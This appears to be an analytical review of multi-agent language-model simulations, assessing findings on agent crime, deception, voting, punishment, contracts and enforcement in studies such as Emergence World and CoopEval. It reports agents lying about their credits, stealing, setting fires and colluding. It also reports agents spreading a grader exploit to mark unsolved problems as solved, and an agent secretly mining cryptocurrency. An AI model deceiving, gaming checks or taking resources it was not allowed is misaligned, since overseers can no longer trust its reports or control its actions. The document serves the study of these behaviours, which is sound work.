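Gemini's world may not have settled. The daily rate of crime is a better guide than the total, which was still rising at the end but would have risen even at a constant rate. The language model that labelled actions flagged about 37 a day in Gemini's world over the first eight dates and about 80 a day over the last nine. Disorder may have levelled off at this higher rate, since there was no clear trend within the nine days, but the last day had the most flags of all, 124. A longer run would be needed to compare two late stretches and tell whether the world had settled.

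### What the first week showed, and what it missed

The second claim is that the worlds had visibly diverged within a week, so early data might predict the outcome. The worlds already looked different on the first day, when five of Grok's agents committed violations and Claude's agents passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inactivity. Two worlds were dead by the end of the week, so their outcomes were already known by then.

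The mixed world's worst day by far was the eleventh, when the labelling model flagged 162 actions, more than in the whole first week. The company links the later plateau in crime to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed restraint.

The Claude world also changed after the first week. The labelling model flagged nothing there for nine days, then flagged 29 deceptive actions over the next eight. In 18 of them, agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, while the town's ledger showed that they had credits left. The other 11 were part of experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims. This change, which a one-week test would have missed, is the study's best evidence of drift over a long run.

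The drift may have begun innocently, since agents that start with only 3 credits may have been telling the truth when they pleaded poverty early on. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because one lie sent to five agents counts five times. Still, Claude's agents competed for credits by lying instead of stealing, and their world had more confirmed lies about credits than any other. Its daily rate was close to that of Grok's world, which had four such lies in about four days.

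### Agreement or conformity

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent were in favour. The company calls this a rubber stamp. The figure partly reflects the voting rule, because a proposal passes as soon as six agents join the proposer, who counts as a yes, and the other three don't have to vote. Agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so the 98 per cent leaves out about a third of the possible voters, some of whom may have disagreed.

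Opposition was still rare, even though the prompt warns agents not to vote for everything. This could reflect conformity, where an agent supports a proposal it would have rejected on its own, but ten copies of one model can also agree without any such pressure. To distinguish the two, a researcher would first have to ask each agent for its view in private. A proposal that clearly harms some agents would be a tougher test.

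More dissent did not mean a healthier society. Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85 per cent approval as healthy, and Gemini's world was in that range. Its voters rejected 27 per cent of 26 proposals, Gizmodo reports. Voters in the mixed world rejected 37 per cent, according to DigiconAsia, and most of that world's agents died.

### Living among other models

The company's third claim, which matters most for deployed agents, is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The company bases this on the finding that Claude's agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other but committed some in the mixed world.

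The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, one of the two agents, committed all three on the tenth day, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. By then Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each.

Kade's three violations in the mixed world look more like retaliation than a new norm, which would probably have led to further crimes. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude-only world, so it may have been just as willing to retaliate there. The sample is also very small, and Kade took more actions in the mixed world (4,122) than in the Claude-only one (1,826). Even if it were equally likely to commit a violation with each action in both worlds, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all three violations fell in the mixed one.

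The difference in deception went the other way. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed world came from a Claude agent, but the Claude-only world had so few episodes that this could easily be chance too. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that Claude's agents stayed honest in their own world and changed among other models, nearly the opposite of what the ledger shows.

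Grok's agents provide stronger evidence that company matters. They committed 4.6 violations per 100 actions among themselves and 0.4 in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of calmer neighbours. Two other explanations are possible:

- Grok played only three roles in the mixed world, while its rate in the Grok-only world covers all ten, including the Conflict Mediator. Comparing the same three roles would remove this problem.
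- In the Grok-only world, one punch often led to another. A neighbour that doesn't hit back ends the chain, even if nobody has learned a new norm.

The paper also argues that violations depend on an agent's model and not its role. But in the mixed world, the Conflict Mediator committed only 3 violations and Flora committed 114, though both ran on Gemini, as did Mira. The counts are uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, while the company's post gives 352 crimes for the same world. The paper also gives two figures for the fires Flora set, 28 in one part and 56 in another.

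Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. But agents in the same place also react to the same events, which could explain the pattern. Researchers would have to trigger some of the hugs themselves to show that agents copy them. For crime, they could put one Gemini-run Flora in a town of nine Claude agents and repeat the run several times. Huynh and colleagues similarly placed one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents in their climate game.

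### Outside reactions and a second season

The press often treated the study as a ranking. Angelo's *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), named a winner and quoted nobody outside Emergence AI about the experiment. The paper warns against ranking the models, partly because the experiment used cheaper ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash instead of each developer's best. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its post ends by calling for formally verified safety systems, which the experiment did not test.

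Some outside researchers find bad behaviour in such worlds unremarkable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the earliest simulations tested whether self-interested agents could cooperate at all, and that the agents cooperated only under the right circumstances. On that view, the lack of violence in the Claude world needs more explanation than Gemini's crimes.

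A second season began in June 2026. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive, it kept the same roles, added Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and introduced unexpected events. The results appeared in September. In *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, 杨 reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and exposed them to phishing and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The power to remove a member can protect a group from an aggressor, but in this case a false claim led the group to misuse it. The report does not make clear whether the targeted agent was strong, which would bear on balancing.

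### Longer runs and smaller ones

AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, has lasted far longer. Shaastra reports that by June 2026 it had been running for 435 days, with 15 agents based on different models. The agents are mostly cooperative, although observers have seen frustration and deception. When a GPT agent struggled with a video game the group had built, a DeepSeek agent began supervising it and demanded updates every 30 seconds. The organisers do not present the project as a controlled experiment. Each agent has its own computer, and nothing in the description suggests that it must compete to survive, so the agents have little reason to fight.

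At the other extreme, *The agents, they just want to talk* describes a small, informal experiment from September 2026 by the blogger snats. Five copies of GPT-5.6 had to "live as long as possible" on a limited budget of output tokens. They could use a tool to draw more from a common pool. Nobody told them that they could also take another agent's tokens by entering its name in the same tool.

In the first run, each agent had 5,000 tokens and a random 64-character name. The agents raced to claim the pool, then began leaving each other helpful notes. In the second run, each agent had 2,000 tokens and a simple name, which it used to sign messages in a shared public file. The agents again raced for the pool, then discovered they could steal from each other. One took 1,750 tokens from another, and some used the file to plan joint thefts.

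Visible names made theft easier, but the agents also started with 60 per cent fewer tokens. Either change could explain the difference, and so could chance, since there is only one featured run of each version. In the first run, the pool refilled by a fixed 1,000 tokens at set times, so overuse could not ruin it, and the same was true of the food sites in Pasichnyk's arena. This weakens snats's comparison of the race for the pool to the tragedy of the commons. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that a much newer model found a way to steal from its neighbours without any prompt about crime, dominance or revenge.

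### Agents outside simulations

There is little public evidence of deployed agents competing with one another for computing power, money or access. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes the closest case, a Google DeepMind research system in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the system had marked the other 34 problems as solved. DeepMind writes that some agents were reluctant at first and gave in to "competitive pressure".

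This is better evidence that bad practice spreads between agents than anything in the simulated town, because the record shows where the trick began and how it spread. However, the agents were competing for credit for solutions, and none had to take anything from another.

In other reported incidents, agents acted against people or organisations instead of one another. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, mentions an agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In the security breach that prompted snats's experiment, the agents reportedly worked together. To study rivalry, researchers would need records from a system where agents with different owners share a limited quota. The records would have to show what each agent requested, what it received and how it responded when another agent claimed the resource first.

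## What rules, punishment and enforcement change

In most of the worlds described so far, an agent that attacked or broke a promise faced only the other agents' reactions. Other experiments keep the agents and add an institution, such as a binding contract, a mediator or a fine. Each one changes what an agent earns from its choices, so a researcher can calculate the effect before running any model.

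### Six ways to remove a temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Two defectors earn 1 each. The table shows how each rule changes the defector's gain, using illustrative payments and penalties.

| Mechanism | What changes | What defecting on a cooperator brings |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember | 4 now, but 1 in later rounds instead of 3 |
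| Reputation | Partners change, but each sees the other's record | 4 now, but less from later partners who hold it against the defector |
| Punishment | The victim can pay 1 to take 3 from the defector | 1, if the victim pays |
| Mediation | Players may hand their move to a mediator, which cooperates only if both do | 1, because the mediator defects in return |
| Binding contract | A defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 | 2 |
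| Blocking | The program refuses the action | Not possible |

Once both sides have signed this contract, an agent earns more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. Mediation doesn't require trust either, because an agent that hands its move over to the mediator never earns less than it would by defecting.

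Repetition and reputation work only if agents expect others to respond to the past. Punishment has the further weakness that the victim uses up its own resources to punish and recovers nothing. Everyone gains if defectors expect punishment, but each agent would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

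*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Six model versions, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were told to maximise their own points. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms and voted on them.

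In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulated population of users shifted towards the models that earned most.

| Mechanism | Average over all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
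| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The published margins of error range from 0.04 for contracts to 0.14 for repetition, so the ranking of the top three mechanisms is less certain than their advantage over having no mechanism.

Without rules that made cooperation advantageous, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. The same models cooperated when such rules were in place, and mostly justified it by their own gain. Selection then raised cooperation further, because models that didn't cooperate earned less. In Willis and colleagues' large common pools, which had no such rules, copying higher earners spread selfishness instead.

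Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although their strongest result for reputation requires the fuller record. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in plain repeated play, so the ranking depends on how the models handled each mechanism. The models handled reputation strangely, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record and, in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating more when the game was less likely to continue.

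Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. If wealth makes agents stronger, a contract could secure cooperation and still help one side become dominant. Agents in CoopEval's games don't carry holdings into a later fight, so the games can't show whether a binding contract would protect a weak ally from a strong one.

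### Contracts and fines in a market

Contracts did much worse in the barter market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Each of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents made one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. A trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Agents programmed to cheat joined in growing numbers after round 50. Over 200 rounds, honest agents averaged 1,556 units with a mediator, 1,209 with communication alone, 1,130 with contracts and 685 when they could pay to punish one another.

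The main difference from CoopEval is probably how much effort a contract took. CoopEval's agents settled the terms once, but these traders had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with communication alone. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 units. Under the published rules, each good costs 1 unit to make, so breaking a contract saves money only if the delivery is more than six goods. Some breaches may have happened because traders ran out of stock.

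Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for punishment to free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody punished, the market should have done about as well as one without punishment. Instead, the market with punishment was already far behind after 50 rounds, at 189 units against 318, before any cheats had joined. The agents may have wasted resources punishing one another, or traded less because they feared punishment. Each condition had only one run, so chance may also have contributed.

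### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) studied costly punishment more directly. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions, then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token an agent spent on sanctions either gave another agent 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. No model had a ratio above 0.88, and GPT-4o never punished.

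Not punishing others may have been sensible, since each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. GPT-4o-mini's groups contributed more than GPT-4o's (14.9 tokens against 13.7) but earned less (41.4 against 48.1), and punishment is the likely reason, judging by the published formulas. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, which Piedrahita and colleagues see as a sign that reasoning encourages free-riding. In CoopEval, newer models defected with or without reasoning, but they were told to maximise their own points, while Piedrahita and colleagues' agents were not.

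In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment slightly reduced cooperation. Across six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, final-round contributions fell by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens when agents could punish, whereas in human groups they had risen by about 12. At three sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. The models were small and older, and they answered with numbers and no reasoning.

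Other experiments also found misdirected or excessive punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a donor game in which Claude agents punished sparingly and gained slightly, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. It also covers an experiment with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful. Cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were punished themselves.

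Agents that write their own rules may avoid spending resources to punish one another. In 30 runs for *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules to adopt, and none proposed this kind of punishment. They left penalties to the program or an overseer.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Cooperation between firms can harm their customers, so an institution may need to break it up. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated two firms that sold the same two products and could avoid competition by each specialising in one. It ran 90 markets with no rule, 90 with a ban written into the prompt, and 90 with a program that issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of markets with no rule, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with enforcement.

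The fines rest on the theory that a penalty deters collusion when its size multiplied by its probability is at least the gain from colluding. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round by dividing the market and 80 by competing. The study's lowest fine, 35 per cent of profit, would deter the firm if its chance of being fined were above 57 per cent. The firms didn't comply from the start, since 81 of the 90 enforced markets had at least one warning or penalty.

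Enforcement also gave the firms more information than the written ban, which never changed. Each round, they received a notice about their status and how to recover it. A version with notices but no fines would show how much the penalties mattered. The program also checked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs in particular. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework and had adjusted its penalties in pilot runs.

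### Blocking crime and punishing it

*Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026, reports four studies in which David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin rebuilt Emergence World, where the all-Grok town had died out within about four days. They did 79 runs, each with ten Grok agents and lasting two or three simulated days. All three researchers designed parts of the protocol and rule system that the studies test. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses before each study and published every run.

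In some towns, the program prevented all crime by refusing every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or burn a building, but one of these towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. When the program instead allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching.

The second study compared blocking with punishment. The table gives totals for five runs of each version.

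| Rule | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 | 3 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 43 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, which has the Conflict Mediator's profile from the original town, committed 90 per cent of all crimes in the second study, 86 per cent in the third and all 71 in the fourth. The profile does not have this effect with every model, since the Gemini agent with the same profile in the original mixed town committed very few violations.

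The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible. Actual punishment can hardly explain the lowest figure, because agents made only 11 reports in those five runs. The prompt told them that a reported crime would always be proven, which may have deterred them. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

Agents in the third study could report a crime from anywhere instead of walking to the police station, and reports rose to about one for every three crimes. Sanctions still did not change the punished agents' behavior. After 49 of 57 sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour.

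Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that these agents follow their prompts and profiles more than the consequences of their actions. However, by their own rough calculation, crime was still profitable. Intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence and a proven report lost it 210, so with a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points. Crime would have stopped being profitable only if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of crimes or the penalty had exceeded about 240 points. A test with a larger penalty could distinguish agents that ignore consequences from agents that commit crimes because they still gain on balance.

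The effect of a penalty may also depend on what it takes away. The market fines reduced profit, which the firms were trying to maximise. Anchor lost influence, but it had a profile written to make it seek conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict.

All of these runs used the same model and lasted only a few days, with three to five runs per version. From the second study on, the researchers used pilots to tune the rewards for crime so that agents would commit at least ten crimes a day. The agents had no way to attack the safeguards themselves.

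### What a blocked attack reveals about an agent

When crimes are blocked, the crime count is zero whether or not the agents would otherwise attack, so attempts are more informative. In the second study, agents in the blocked towns made 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor, compared with 191 crimes in the towns without rules. But the other agents may have stayed peaceful only because they had read in the prompt that crimes would fail. A refused attack brings no reward, so an agent that attacks for gain has no reason to keep trying.

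One could test the agents' dispositions by lifting the block on attacks partway through every run and telling the agents in only half of the runs. If attacks began only where the agents knew, the rule had been restraining them. If no attacks began in either half, the agents would be peaceful, at least under that world's incentives.

A block is useful whatever the agents' dispositions, but it prevents only the actions on its list. The agents in the rebuilt town could still mislead one another or agree to act against a third agent, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure either behaviour. Blocking violence may therefore lead agents to compete for dominance through votes, trade or persuasion instead.

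### Who restrains the enforcer?

An enforcer that can punish everyone but that nobody can punish is dominant even if it owns nothing. In CoopEval and the simulated markets, a program with no stake in the outcome enforced the rules. This power is dangerous when a participant holds it, as SovSim's kings did, and most of them emptied the pool.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one of five agents a manager that could fine or reward the others. They report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish it. But the groups with managers could also talk, while the groups in the 16 per cent figure could not. In a separate test, talking alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95 per cent, so the manager probably added little. They also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

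The agents could vote the manager out every five rounds, but seldom did. Groups made up of a single model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues report that challengers split the opposing votes. If so, the manager's opponents failed to unite against the most powerful agent. The voters also had little to fear from a manager, since it could not take tokens for itself. When the manager received a salary, the number of models that privately offered favours for votes rose from two of the six to five.

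Agents can also write rules that favour themselves. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which rival agents settled a conflict with a performance tournament. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

The fourth study of the rebuilt town tested a dishonest enforcer. The ten agents belonged to three organisations, and Anchor's organisation hosted the town and judged complaints. With an honest host, there were no crimes. The researchers then scripted the host to cheat. It allowed 71 crimes by its own side, upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations, punishing an innocent agent each time. When every organisation checked actions and complaints for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

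The other organisations' agents never acted against the host. They filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from 3 on the first, but nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents. This is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to balance against the host, because the prompt told them, falsely, that a reported crime would be proven, and the program blocked any attack they tried. Expelling an agent would not have removed the host either. If the rebuilt town kept the original 70 per cent voting rule, their six votes were one short of the number needed to expel anyone, and the seventh would have had to come from the host's own side. That was possible in principle, because 39 of Anchor's 71 crimes were against members of its own organisation.

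Dividing the power to enforce worked when one of three organisations cheated. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test whether it works when two cheat together, the case that matters most in theories of three competing actors.
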